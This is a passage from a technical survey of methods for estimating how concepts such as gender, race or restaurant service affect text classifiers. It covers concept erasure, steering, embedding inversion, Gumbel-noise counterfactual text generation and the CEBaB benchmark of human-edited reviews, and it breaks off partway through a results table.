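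Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP on word vectors, which represent single words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling masculine from feminine words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, about the same as guessing. They also compared removing ten learned directions with removing ten that people had picked using word pairs such as "he" and "she". Accuracy fell to 54.4% with the learned directions removed but only to 80.7% with the hand-picked ones removed, so much of the information about gender lay in directions that people had not thought of.

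### LEACE and the smallest sufficient change

Every round of INLP can also remove information about other things. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, tested a single projection that removes the direction between the average representations of the two groups. For gender in word vectors, it worked about as well as many rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining information less.

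Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why averages matter. A linear classifier's average score for a group depends only on the group's average representation. If all groups have the same average, no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess, as measured by any of the usual loss functions, and the reverse also holds. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance:

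r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. The matrix W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. We can calculate all of these directly from averages and covariances, without training probes.

The smallest change that erases a concept may not set its coordinate to zero. In the toy case, suppose that both numbers average 0 over all reviews, that the second has the same average for good and bad service, and that the best linear prediction of the first number is half the second. LEACE then replaces the 3 with 0.5 × 4 = 2, because the part of the first number that the second one predicts carries no linear information about service. The result is (2, 4), which gives a probability of 0.86, so removing service lowers the score by only 0.05, compared with 0.22 before.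 Both edits prevent a linear probe from detecting service, so the measured effect of removing a concept depends on the erasure method.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

Researchers used to train a probe to predict a property from a model's representations and take high accuracy as a sign that the model relied on that property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this inference on BERT by using INLP to erase a grammatical property from its final representations and measuring how often it still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the word was visible in the input, so BERT's accuracy before erasure was about 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as INLP had.

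| Property | Accuracy of the probe | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependencies | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Erasing the coarse part of speech hurt them a lot, mainly for function words. When the word was hidden from BERT, this erasure cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Across the six properties studied, the probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage that erasure caused.

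Belrose and colleagues later repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE removed 17, and its effect was mild until layer 8 and largest at layer 11. They attribute the difference to the damage INLP does to other information, so anyone relying on INLP would have looked in the wrong part of the network.

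Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, moved from erasing a property to reversing it. Their method, AlterRep, starts from the directions that INLP finds. It splits a representation h into a component along each direction w and a remainder h_N that the probes do not use. Then it gives each component the sign that the probes associate with the desired value:

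h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w · h| w

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |w · h| w

With α = 1, a component with the wrong sign changes sign but keeps its magnitude, so (3, 4) becomes (−3, 4). A larger α makes the edit stronger.

They tested AlterRep on sentences like "The skater the officers love is happy", with "is" hidden from BERT. To choose "is" over "are", BERT has to identify the hidden verb as outside the relative clause "the officers love". Editing the verb's representation to encode that it is inside the clause should make BERT more likely to choose "are". Edits to the middle layers did this, raising the probability of an error by up to 14 percentage points from a baseline of 8%. The edit had no significant effect when both nouns were singular or both plural, and edits along random directions produced no such pattern. Probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer, but only edits to the middle layers had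 the expected effect.

This pattern of results is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy would be. Damaging a representation can easily make a model worse, but it is unlikely to produce one particular grammatical error only in the sentences where the grammar predicts it.

### Changing a value by regression

A mirror image is a convenient choice, but texts with the other value of a concept need not lie there. Lemberger and Saillenfest instead estimated where they do lie. Their 2024 method splits a representation x into two parts. The part x∥ lies in the directions that correlate with the concept, and x⊥ is everything perpendicular to them. A concept with k values has at most k − 1 such directions, so in BERT's 768-number representation, gender takes up one dimension and a three-valued race concept takes up two. The method keeps x⊥ and replaces x∥ with a prediction:

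x∥(z) = W(z) x⊥ + b(z)

For each concept value z, a linear regression finds W(z) and b(z) from real texts that have that value. To change good service into bad, a researcher puts the review's own x⊥ into the regression for bad service. LEACE in effect makes the same kind of prediction with a single regression for all texts. In the toy case, suppose the first number in bad-service reviews is on average 3 less than half the second. The prediction is then 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1, so the representation becomes (−1, 4) and the probability becomes 0.57.

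Lemberger and Saillenfest argue that this edit meets Pearl's definition of a counterfactual. In their structural causal model, the concept, x⊥ and some noise determine x∥, and the two parts together determine the classifier's output. They assume that representations follow a normal distribution for each concept value and that the concept has no influence on x⊥. They then follow Pearl's three steps, which are to infer the noise from the observed representation, change the concept's value, and recompute x∥. The model has a separate noise term for each concept value, so only the term for good service can be inferred from a good-service review. Because the term for bad service remains unknown, the counterfactual x∥ is random, and its average equals the regression's prediction.

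Separate noise terms change the result here, as they did for the diner's opinion of the ambiance. Suppose the first number in good-service reviews is on average half the second plus 3, which predicts 5 for this review. The actual number is 3, or 2 less than predicted. If the same noise applied under bad service, the counterfactual would also be 2 less than predicted, at −3, and the probability would be 0.33 instead of 0.57. Lemberger and Saillenfest reject shared noise because it would impose a geometric relation between each text and its counterfactual that nothing about how texts are written justifies. As a result, their edit discards whatever was peculiar to this review along the concept's direction. Their argument also concerns a causal model of representations, which they built to match the regression. It would take an experiment to find out whether a rewritten review would have the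 same representation as the edited one.

### Comparing edited representations with edited texts

To answer it, they built EEEC+, a larger relative of the EEEC dataset that Feder and colleagues used for CausaLM. Each version has 40,000 two-sentence texts, assembled from sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote and people reviewed. Race has three values instead of two (white, African American and Asian American), so each text can be changed to either of two other races. The new names come from North Carolina voter registrations. For every text in the *Balanced* version, a program swaps the markers of gender or race to produce a true counterfactual text, such as by changing "Heidi" and "her" to "Hugh" and "him". In the *Aggressive* version, 80% of the joyful texts and 20% of the others describe a woman or, in the race experiment, an African American.

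The classifier predicted the mood of each text from BERT's representation. The table gives average differences between its predictions, calculated as half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. CausaLM's figures use the full sum, which is twice as large for the same changes.

| Concept and training data | True effect | Estimated effect | Gap between edited representation and edited text |
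|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, *Balanced* | 0.159 | 0.013 | 0.158 |
| Gender, *Aggressive* | 0.225 | 0.280 | 0.237 |
| Race, *Balanced* | 0.161 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Race, *Aggressive* | 0.192 | 0.211 | 0.228 |

The average estimates are fairly close to the true effects with the *Aggressive* data, but close to zero with the *Balanced* data, where the true effects are about 0.16. Lemberger and Saillenfest expected low estimates for a classifier without a planted bias. The true effect probably stays high because replacing "Heidi" with "Hugh" also changes everything else that BERT associates with those names, and an edit to one or two dimensions cannot reproduce that.

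The last column, which is more troubling, shows how far the prediction for the edited representation was from the prediction for the truly edited text. Using the original text as its own counterfactual would give an error equal to the true effect in the first column. The edited representations did no better than this for the *Balanced* data and slightly worse for the *Aggressive* data, so a good average effect can conceal poor counterfactuals for individual texts.

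Lemberger and Saillenfest reply that a minority of texts causes most of the problem. For gender in the *Aggressive* version, the correlation between estimated and true individual effects is above 0.75 for the best 66% of texts. But they ranked the texts by how closely the two predictions agreed, which requires the true counterfactuals, so a user without them could not tell which estimates to trust.

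They also used CEBaB, whose human-edited restaurant reviews are more natural. Changing service from negative to positive raised the classifier's rating by 1.36 stars when people edited the review and by 2.02 stars when the regression edited the representation. The regression also overestimated the effects of food (2.15 instead of 1.83) and ambiance (1.73 instead of 1.24) and underestimated the effect of noise (0.53 instead of 0.73). Substituting a different real review with the right concept values came closer to the effects of the human edits for all four concepts. For individual reviews, the regression estimated the size of an effect better than this substitution did, but was slightly worse at estimating its direction, meaning which ratings gained probability and which lost it.

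The method is perhaps most useful for finding patterns of bias. Lemberger and Saillenfest applied it to a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. Among the male interior designers whom the classifier labeled correctly after the method changed their encoded gender to female, it had originally labeled 38% as architects. The method also found eight of the ten most affected pairs of occupations that an earlier study had identified by swapping gendered words in the texts.

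### Traces that a linear edit leaves behind

INLP and LEACE remove only the information that a linear classifier can use. After INLP had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the gender of words to chance, a small neural network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy. The remaining information matters when the edit comes early in the network, but not when the part of the explained model after the edit is linear, since that part can't use it either. Elazar and colleagues erased the part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers and found that probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, because those layers had largely rebuilt the information. An edit can therefore show no effect even though the model relies on the concept, which is why the AlterRep paper advises caution about negative results.

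*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear probe with a neural network and removes the information that the network uses at each point. This removes more information about the concept, but another kind of network may still detect it. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every classifier without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a representation could encode the concept like a cipher.

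Even linear erasure is incomplete within subgroups. The INLP paper points out that gender can be unreadable across all biographies but readable among nurses alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore treats erasure over a whole dataset and erasure within each class as separate requirements. An experiment with LEACE suggests why the distinction matters. Erasing gender from a profession classifier's representations reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their true profession from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised it again to 0.158.

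### Correlated concepts that disappear too

The opposite error is to remove too much. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can pick up features that merely correlate with the concept, even when the concept's own features are enough to classify every example correctly. The extra features help it separate the hardest examples by a wider margin.

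In the toy representation, a classifier that ignores service and has weights 0 and 0.2 gives (3, 4) and (−3, 4) the same probability, 0.69. If food, encoded in the second number, correlates with service, the probe might learn the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). Projecting this direction away turns (3, 4) into (−0.84, 1.12) and leaves (−3, 4) unchanged, so the probabilities become 0.56 and 0.69. The classifier appears to have used service, but its output did not depend on service until the edit made it do so.

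Kumar and colleagues found both problems in practice. They trained classifiers on texts that all had the same value of a concept, so that the classifiers could not learn to use it, and then applied INLP. An ideal eraser would have left their accuracy unchanged. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where the concept was the presence of negation words, accuracy fell to the level of guessing whenever concept and label were correlated. On two Twitter tasks it fell below 60%. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In one synthetic test, concept and label agreed in 80% of texts. When the classifier's accuracy started to drop, changing the concept in the text moved its probability by about 25 points, more than before any erasure.

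Someone using amnesic probing would conclude from such drops that the classifiers had used the concept. The method's random-direction control does not guard against this, because random directions probably carry less information about the task than correlated ones. In a second, more informative control, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the erased property back as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered for most properties but reached only 74% for syntactic dependencies, which suggests that INLP had also removed other useful information.

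The same weakness explains much of INLP's overestimation on EEEC, and LEACE has it too. If good service usually comes with good food, the average representations of good-service and bad-service reviews also differ in food, and LEACE removes that difference too. The regression method finds its directions from the same covariance, which may be why it overestimated the effect of service on CEBaB. A newer eraser, SPLINCE, preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes. This protects the classifier's accuracy, but an explanation also requires the control concepts to stay unchanged.

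### Inputs that the classifier has never seen

An edited representation may not resemble that of any real text, so the classifier's output may reflect the unusual input more than the missing concept. Repeated projection makes this problem worse. Kumar and colleagues showed that INLP keeps shrinking the representation and can eventually reduce it to zero. To erase syntactic dependencies, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, but removing that many at random was enough to cut word accuracy from 94% to 12%. Most of the damage in that experiment therefore can't be attributed to the loss of dependency information.

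Steering can also move a representation outside the region that real texts occupy. The AlterRep experiments used α = 4, which in the toy case would turn (3, 4) into (−12, 4) and change the probability to 0.005. If no real review has a first number below −5, that probability describes the classifier's behavior on a representation that real reviews never produce. Lemberger and Saillenfest's regression is safer because its target is the average position of real texts with the new value. LEACE also limits the risk by keeping its changes small.

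### Editing the features of a sparse autoencoder

Recent work often looks for directions without labels, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a representation h as a much longer list of features z, most of them zero for any one text, and then rebuilds h from them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept. To steer with a feature, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) sets it to a chosen value α and leaves the other features alone:

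z′ = z ⊙ (1 − m) + α m

h′ = decode(z′) + e

The mask m is 1 for the chosen feature and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The term e adds back what the autoencoder did not reproduce, so its errors do not count as part of the effect. Setting α to 0 removes the feature.

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, used removal to explain seven classifiers, from BERT to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Their system, ClassifSAE, trains the autoencoder together with a small classifier trained to reproduce the explained model's decisions, which concentrates the relevant information in about 20 features. They set one feature at a time to zero and counted how often the decision changed among texts where the feature was active. Averaging over all texts would hide rare but important features, because if a feature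 is active in 1% of texts and removing it changes the decision in half of those, only 0.5% of all decisions change.

Removing an active ClassifSAE feature changed 17.6% of the Llama model's decisions on average, compared with 7.3% for HI-Concept, a method that trains its concepts to have large effects. For BERT, HI-Concept had the larger effect, at 29.7% compared with 9.9% for ClassifSAE. Le Bail and colleagues treat a higher figure as better, but a large effect is not necessarily an accurate estimate of the concept's effect. A feature that mixes service with food would change more decisions than a feature for service alone, and INLP's inflated estimates would have scored well on this measure. Checking accuracy would require texts in which someone had changed the concept itself.

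Researchers also have to interpret the features. SAEfarer, a tool introduced by Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, shows the passages that activate a feature alongside the classifier's predictions and errors. These displays can suggest which concepts matter, but they show correlations, which may be confounded. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) uses probes to rank features by how well they predict a concept, then has people select the ones to steer with. Some of the ranked features represented specific linguistic markers and others broad topics, so the choice of feature partly determines which concept the experiment changes.

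## Turning a change inside the model into a readable text

In the toy example, reversing the quality of service turned (3, 4) into (−3, 4), but nobody can tell from the new numbers what review they represent. The review might describe the same dinner with a ruder waiter, or it might also describe worse food. Two methods from 2024 produce a sentence that corresponds to such an edit. One trains a second model to turn representations back into text. The other takes sentences that a language model wrote and estimates what the model would have written if its internals had been different but its random choices had stayed the same.

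### Learning to reverse an encoder

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, chain three operations:

s′ = invert(edit(encode(s)))

The encoder is GTR-base, a language model that turns a passage into one list of numbers by averaging the representations of its words. The edit to that list can be LEACE or any steering method. Vec2Text then does the inversion, turning the edited list back into text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text to show that stored representations can leak private text.

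Training data for an inverter is easy to make, because anyone can encode millions of passages and keep the pairs. Vec2Text first trains a model to produce the passage from its representation. On passages of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), this first guess never matched the original exactly. A second model, the corrector, receives the target representation, the guess, the guess's representation and the difference between the two representations. It learns to output the original passage, and its output becomes the next guess. Morris and colleagues ran 50 rounds of correction, keeping the candidates whose representations were closest to the target, and recovered 92% of the passages exactly.

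Longer texts are much harder to recover exactly. With an OpenAI encoder, the exact recovery rate was 60.9% for passages of about 32 tokens and 8.0% for passages averaging 81 tokens. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) extends the same design to newer commercial encoders.

Avitan and colleagues trained their inverter on 64-token passages from Wikipedia and then on short biographies from the web, each labeled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. They also inverted unedited representations to see what the inverter changes by itself. It paraphrases and sometimes alters numbers and places. The reconstructions were also more predictable to a language model than the originals, so the inverter probably smooths out unusual wording.

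### What a change of gender does to a biography

Avitan and colleagues steered the model with MiMiC, which shifts and rescales the representations of men's biographies so that their average and covariance match those of women's biographies, or the reverse. A stronger version, MiMiC+, also moves the representations further along the line between the two averages.

These edits change more than gender in the resulting sentences. In one pair, a doctor certified by the American Board of Pediatrics becomes a woman certified by the American Academy of Nurse Practitioners. In another, a man with an MD in Fayetteville, Arkansas, becomes a woman with a nursing credential. Doctors' titles often change from "Dr." to "Ms."

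Avitan and colleagues looked for such patterns across thousands of biographies by comparing word frequencies after the edit with those in the unedited reconstructions. Changing men to women made "maternal" and "domestic" more common and "hardware" and "enterprise" less common. The opposite change made "developer" and "managers" more common and "classrooms" and "caring" less common. They conclude that the encoder associates gender with much more than names and pronouns. Gender correlates with profession in these biographies, so the edit probably changed both, as Kumar and colleagues' work on probes would predict. Some of the stereotyped detail may also come from the inverter, which learned from the same biographies what usually follows "she".

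Human annotators judged 100 pairs for each kind of edit. When MiMiC changed women to men, the share of biographies read as male rose from 3% to 82%. In the other direction, the share read as female rose from 10% to 86%. LEACE should make gender unclear by erasing it, but annotators called only 8% of the women's biographies and 4% of the men's unclear. They read 66% of the women's and 64% of the men's as male. These two shares are nearly equal, which suggests that the original gender no longer had much influence on the text. The biographies still read as gendered because English biographies normally need a pronoun, and the inverter usually produced "he".

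Avitan and colleagues report that most edits did not significantly harm readability or grammar, but their test counted every tie against the original text. For women's biographies edited with LEACE, annotators found the original more readable in 55 cases and the edited text in 16, with 29 ties, so those who had a preference clearly favored the original. Changing men to women with MiMiC did better, with 41 votes for the original and 44 for the edited text.

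The new biographies also served as training data. Avitan and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a person's profession and measured the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized the right one:

| Training data | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.42 | 14.27 |
| Unedited reconstructions | 81.52 | 13.69 |
| Originals without gender words | 85.33 | 11.22 |
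| Originals plus LEACE texts | 86.59 | 12.95 |
| Originals plus MiMiC texts | 86.12 | 12.13 |
| Originals plus MiMiC+ texts | 85.76 | 10.59 |

All three additions narrowed the gap with little change in accuracy, but only MiMiC+ did better than the much simpler step of deleting gendered words. The comparison also lacks a classifier trained on the originals plus their unedited reconstructions, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from changing the gender and how much from having twice as many texts.

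### Edited representations that match no text

An inverter always returns a sentence, even if no sentence has the representation it received. For models that generate text, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different inputs almost surely lead to different internal states, and it gives an algorithm that recovers the exact input from an unedited state. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering such a model almost surely produces a state that no input could produce. Intuitively, there are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so their states are isolated points in a continuous space, and a step from one of them in a chosen direction has practically no chance of landing on another.

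When Mishra and colleagues searched token by token for the text closest to a steered state, they usually got the original prompt back. Someone who read only that text would conclude that the steering had done nothing, although it had changed the model's answers.

These theorems do not cover sentence encoders such as GTR-base, but the counting intuition also applies to them. The text from Avitan and colleagues' pipeline is therefore an approximation whose quality varies. A user can check it by encoding the new text and measuring how far the result is from the edited representation. Small deviations may matter, since Morris and colleagues found that random noise that reduced search quality by only 2% cut the word overlap of their reconstructions to 13% of its former level.

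### The noise behind each word

The second method avoids inversion by going back to how the sentence came about. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and a token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. One way to draw a token with these probabilities is to add random noise to each logit and take the highest sum:

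next token = the w with the largest ℓ(w) + U(w)

Here ℓ(w) is the logit and U(w) is the noise. Each word is chosen with the probability the model assigns it if the U(w) are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution. One can produce each draw by picking a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln u).

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses this to represent a language model as a structural causal model. The noise values are the background variables, and together with the prompt and the model's weights, they determine everything else. An intervention changes the weights or the representations, which changes the logits but not the noise.

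Suppose a model has written "The waiter was" and has two possible next words. "Friendly" has a logit of 1.0 and noise of 0.2, and "rude" has a logit of 0.5 and noise of 0.1. Steering the model toward bad service changes the logits to 0.4 and 0.9:

before: friendly 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2, rude 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6

after: friendly 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, rude 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0

The model originally generated "friendly", but with the same noise the steered model would have generated "rude". The procedure then moves to the next position, with "rude" now in the model's input.

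### Recovering the noise afterwards

Usually nobody has stored the noise, and only the sentence remains. Hindsight sampling draws noise values that are consistent with it. For each position in the sentence, Ravfogel and colleagues:

1. Draw the winning sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the total of e^ℓ(w) over all tokens. In the example, the shift is ln(e^1.0 + e^0.5) = 1.47.
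2. Draw the sum for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's own logit, allowing only values below the winning sum.
3. Subtract the logits from the sums, which leaves the noise.

If the sums come out as 1.2 and 0.6, the noise is 0.2 and 0.1, as above. They could equally come out as 2.5 and 0.3, which gives noise of 1.5 and −0.2. In that case the sums after the intervention are 1.9 and 0.7, so the waiter stays friendly. Over many draws, "friendly" turns into "rude" 39% of the time. One sentence therefore has a distribution of counterfactuals, and each draw gives one of them. Recovering the noise, changing the model and running it again are the steps Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

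### Why a fresh sample is not a counterfactual

A simpler procedure is to steer the model and let it write again with new noise. This gives the right probabilities for the steered model, but it reveals little about how the intervention changes a particular sentence. In the example, "friendly" has a probability of 0.62 before the intervention and 0.38 after it. Two independent samples, one from each model, differ 53% of the time, but two from the unchanged model already differ 47% of the time. With shared noise, the unchanged model always produces the same word again and the steered model produces a different one 24% of the time, so every difference is due to the intervention. Fresh samples are good enough for estimating an average effect such as CaCE, but not an individual effect.

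Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, independently developed a similar method for changes to the text instead of the model. They save the state of the random number generator while the model writes, so they don't need hindsight sampling. In one test, Llama 3 wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, and they changed the name to Maeve. The story diverged after a few words when they used new noise. When they reused the old noise, Maeve sailed the same seas to the same island in almost the same sentences before the plot changed. Lyra lost everything, while Maeve got her lost love back. Across 2,000 prompts and two models, reusing the noise kept the new text closer to the original than using new noise did.

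The researchers also had Llama 3 generate synthetic census records. The men and women in these records had the same median income, so comparing the two groups showed no bias. But when the researchers changed each person's sex and reused the original sampling noise, incomes stayed the same or fell for most men changed to women, and stayed the same or rose for most women changed to men.

All of this assumes that the model chooses tokens by adding Gumbel noise. Other samplers give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, as the two accounts of the diner's opinion of the ambiance did. One common sampler lines up the tokens on a scale from 0 to 1, gives each a segment as long as its probability, and picks a random point. Say tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the point is 0.52, which falls on B. An intervention changes the probabilities to 0.55, 0.40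 and 0.05. The same point now falls on A, even though B's probability grew proportionally more than A's. If B had come first in the line, any point that fell on B before the intervention would still fall on B.

With Gumbel noise, a token can be replaced only by one whose probability has risen relative to its own, a property called counterfactual stability. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms also have this property. They argue for Gumbel noise because, when choosing among three or more options, it is the only independent, identically distributed noise that gives the right probabilities when added to the logits. This makes Gumbel noise a natural choice, but using it is still an assumption.

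*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) rejects the premise that there is hidden noise to hold fixed. It treats randomness as a basic feature of the model, so a counterfactual can be generated by ordinary sampling. For explaining a classifier, the older approach of holding the noise fixed seems more useful, because without shared noise the original and counterfactual texts also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the concept.

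### How far narrow edits spread

Shared noise gives a strict test of whether an edit is as narrow as intended. Ravfogel and colleagues took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and had a model continue each one for up to 25 tokens. Then they recovered the noise, applied an intervention and generated the counterfactual. Because the sentences were unrelated to the intervention, an ideal edit would have left nearly all of them unchanged.

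The narrowest edits used MEMIT, a technique that rewrites a single fact with a small update to the model's weights. One edit changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome, and another changed the koala's habitat from Australia to New Zealand, both in GPT2-XL, a model from 2019. Even so, the original and counterfactual texts differed by 10–15%, measured by the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Instruction tuning and steering for gender or honesty all had larger effects.

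In the five randomly chosen pairs printed for each intervention, each of the two MEMIT edits left four continuations unchanged. Steering GPT2-XL for gender changed all five, as did steering the newer Llama 3, which moved a moth from Sri Lanka to New Guinea. The koala edit's one change was similar, placing a species native to Mexico in Switzerland. In biographies, gender steering turned an assistant professor of education into a microbiologist. In another case it changed "she" to "he", although it was meant to make men's biographies resemble women's.

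These distances probably overstate how much of the model an edit disturbs. Once one word differs, the model predicts later words from a different text, which may be enough to change them. The method also ties the noise to word positions, so if the new sentence has one extra word near the beginning, the noise that favored "museum" as the twelfth word now applies one word too early. Edit distance therefore can't distinguish a single early word change from disruption throughout the model. Still, a user who wants a text that differs in a single concept gets all the other changes too, whatever caused them.

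Ravfogel and colleagues looked at 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactuals mentioned Rome, while 45.4% still placed the museum in Paris. Those that mentioned Rome often changed other details too. For example, one sentence said the Louvre was founded in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre, and its counterfactual said it was founded in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such changes either to side effects of the edit or to associations the model already had. A pope is a plausible founder for a Roman museum, so the word "Rome" alone might have led the model to mention one. One could test this by putting "Rome" into the original sentence, as Chatzi and colleagues would, and letting the unedited model continue with the same noise. If the pope still appeared, the model's existing associations would be enough to explain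 the change.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) addresses the limits of working with tokens by reasoning about an output's meaning instead of its exact words. Someone must define the relevant meanings or use a method to find them, and the approach needs many more samples from the model.

### Scoring the new text with a separate classifier

Both methods produce ordinary text, so any classifier can score it, even one available only through an online service. The meaning of the change in score depends on where the text came from.

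With inversion, the researcher can start from a real review or biography, but edits the encoder's representation of it, and the classifier under study may represent gender quite differently. The new text is best compared with the text reconstructed from the unedited representation, because comparing it with the original would count the inverter's paraphrasing as an effect of the concept. Even then, the pediatrician who became a nurse practitioner would be a poor test of whether a profession classifier relies on gender, because the text now describes another profession and the classifier *should* change its answer. Avitan and colleagues used their texts to train classifiers, not to estimate the effect of gender on an existing one.

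Gumbel counterfactuals fit best when a language model wrote the texts. For example, if a filter screens a chatbot's messages, the difference between the filter's scores for the original and counterfactual messages shows how an intervention on the chatbot affects the filter's decisions. This difference measures the effect of the whole intervention, so if steering for gender also changes a professor's field, it reflects both changes.

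A text written by a person has no true Gumbel noise to recover. Hindsight sampling can still find noise with which a language model *would* have produced the text, but the model is then a stand-in for the author. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) tests this on students' summaries, with the aim of rewriting them to match a different grade. A student's misspelled word may have a logit far below that of the model's highest-scoring word. The noise has to be larger than this gap for the misspelled word to be chosen, and reusing such noise tends to produce the same word again. McNichols and colleagues therefore multiply the noise by a small factor, 0.1 for the summaries, so that it favors the original wording by an adjustable amount.

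McNichols and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model to write for a given grade. Its rewrites scored 0.324 for similarity to the original without the recovered noise and 0.391 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the noise lowered agreement between the intended and actual grades only slightly, from 0.688 to 0.668. With a model trained only to imitate students, similarity rose to 0.795 but agreement on the grade dropped to about zero, so the rewrites kept the student's words and failed to change the quality. McNichols and colleagues describe their texts as counterfactuals under a stand-in model of writing, and note that real students plan, revise and go back to earlier sentences. Likewise, the noise recovered from a restaurant review describes how Llama 3 might have come to write those words, and the diner may have had quite different reasons for writing them.

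## Testing explanations against reviews edited by people

By 2022, researchers had several ways to estimate a concept's effect on a classifier but no common test for comparing them. Developers had usually evaluated each method alone, often on synthetic sentences like those in EEEC. Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark) to score different methods against the same reference effects, using texts based on real restaurant reviews.

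### Building the dataset

The collection began with 2,299 short reviews of 1,084 US restaurants, which diners had posted on the booking site OpenTable in 2010. Abraham and colleagues report that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform edited the reviews in January and February 2022 for $0.25 per edit. In each task, the worker had to make a review positive about one concept (food, service, ambiance or noise level), make it negative about that concept, or hide the diner's opinion of it, while keeping everything else the same. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts.

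The CEBaB paper illustrates the scheme with the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." In this simplified example, the original review has 4 stars and does not mention noise.

| Goal of the edit | Edited review | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Food negative | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 2 |
| Food unknown | Excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 3 |
| Ambiance negative | Excellent lobster, but lousy decor and rude waiter. | 3 |
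| Ambiance unknown | Excellent lobster, but rude waiter. | 3 |
| Service positive | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 5 |
| Service unknown | Excellent lobster and decor. | 5 |
| Noise positive | Excellent lobster, decor, and music, but rude waiter. | 4 |
| Noise negative | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter, and noisy. | 3 |

Five other workers then judged whether a text was positive or negative about a concept or did not mention it, and five rated the whole review from 1 to 5 stars. For 99% of the edits, at least three of the five judges chose the concept label that the editor intended. At least three of the five raters agreed on the star rating for 88% of the texts.

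Two texts form an edit pair if they come from the same original review and differ in only one concept label. The original lobster review and the friendly-waiter version are a pair, and so are the terrible-lobster version and the one without lobster. CEBaB contains 9,768 such pairs. The reference effect for a pair is the difference between the classifier's outputs for its two texts, so anyone can compute it for a new classifier without collecting more data.

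The classifiers in the 2022 experiments trained on only one text from each family of edits. A classifier that saw the same review with a rude waiter and with a friendly one could learn the effect of service directly from the contrast, which ordinary reviews don't allow. Editing one concept at a time probably also makes good food and good service appear together less often than in unedited reviews. If so, ignoring confounding hurts a method's results less on CEBaB than it would elsewhere.

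### How people and BERT responded to the edits

Because people rated both texts in a pair, CEBaB also shows how each concept affects human ratings. Abraham and colleagues compared these effects with those on a BERT classifier that predicts the number of stars. The table gives the average change in stars:

| Concept | Negative to positive: people | BERT | Negative to unknown: people | BERT | Positive to unknown: people | BERT |
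|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
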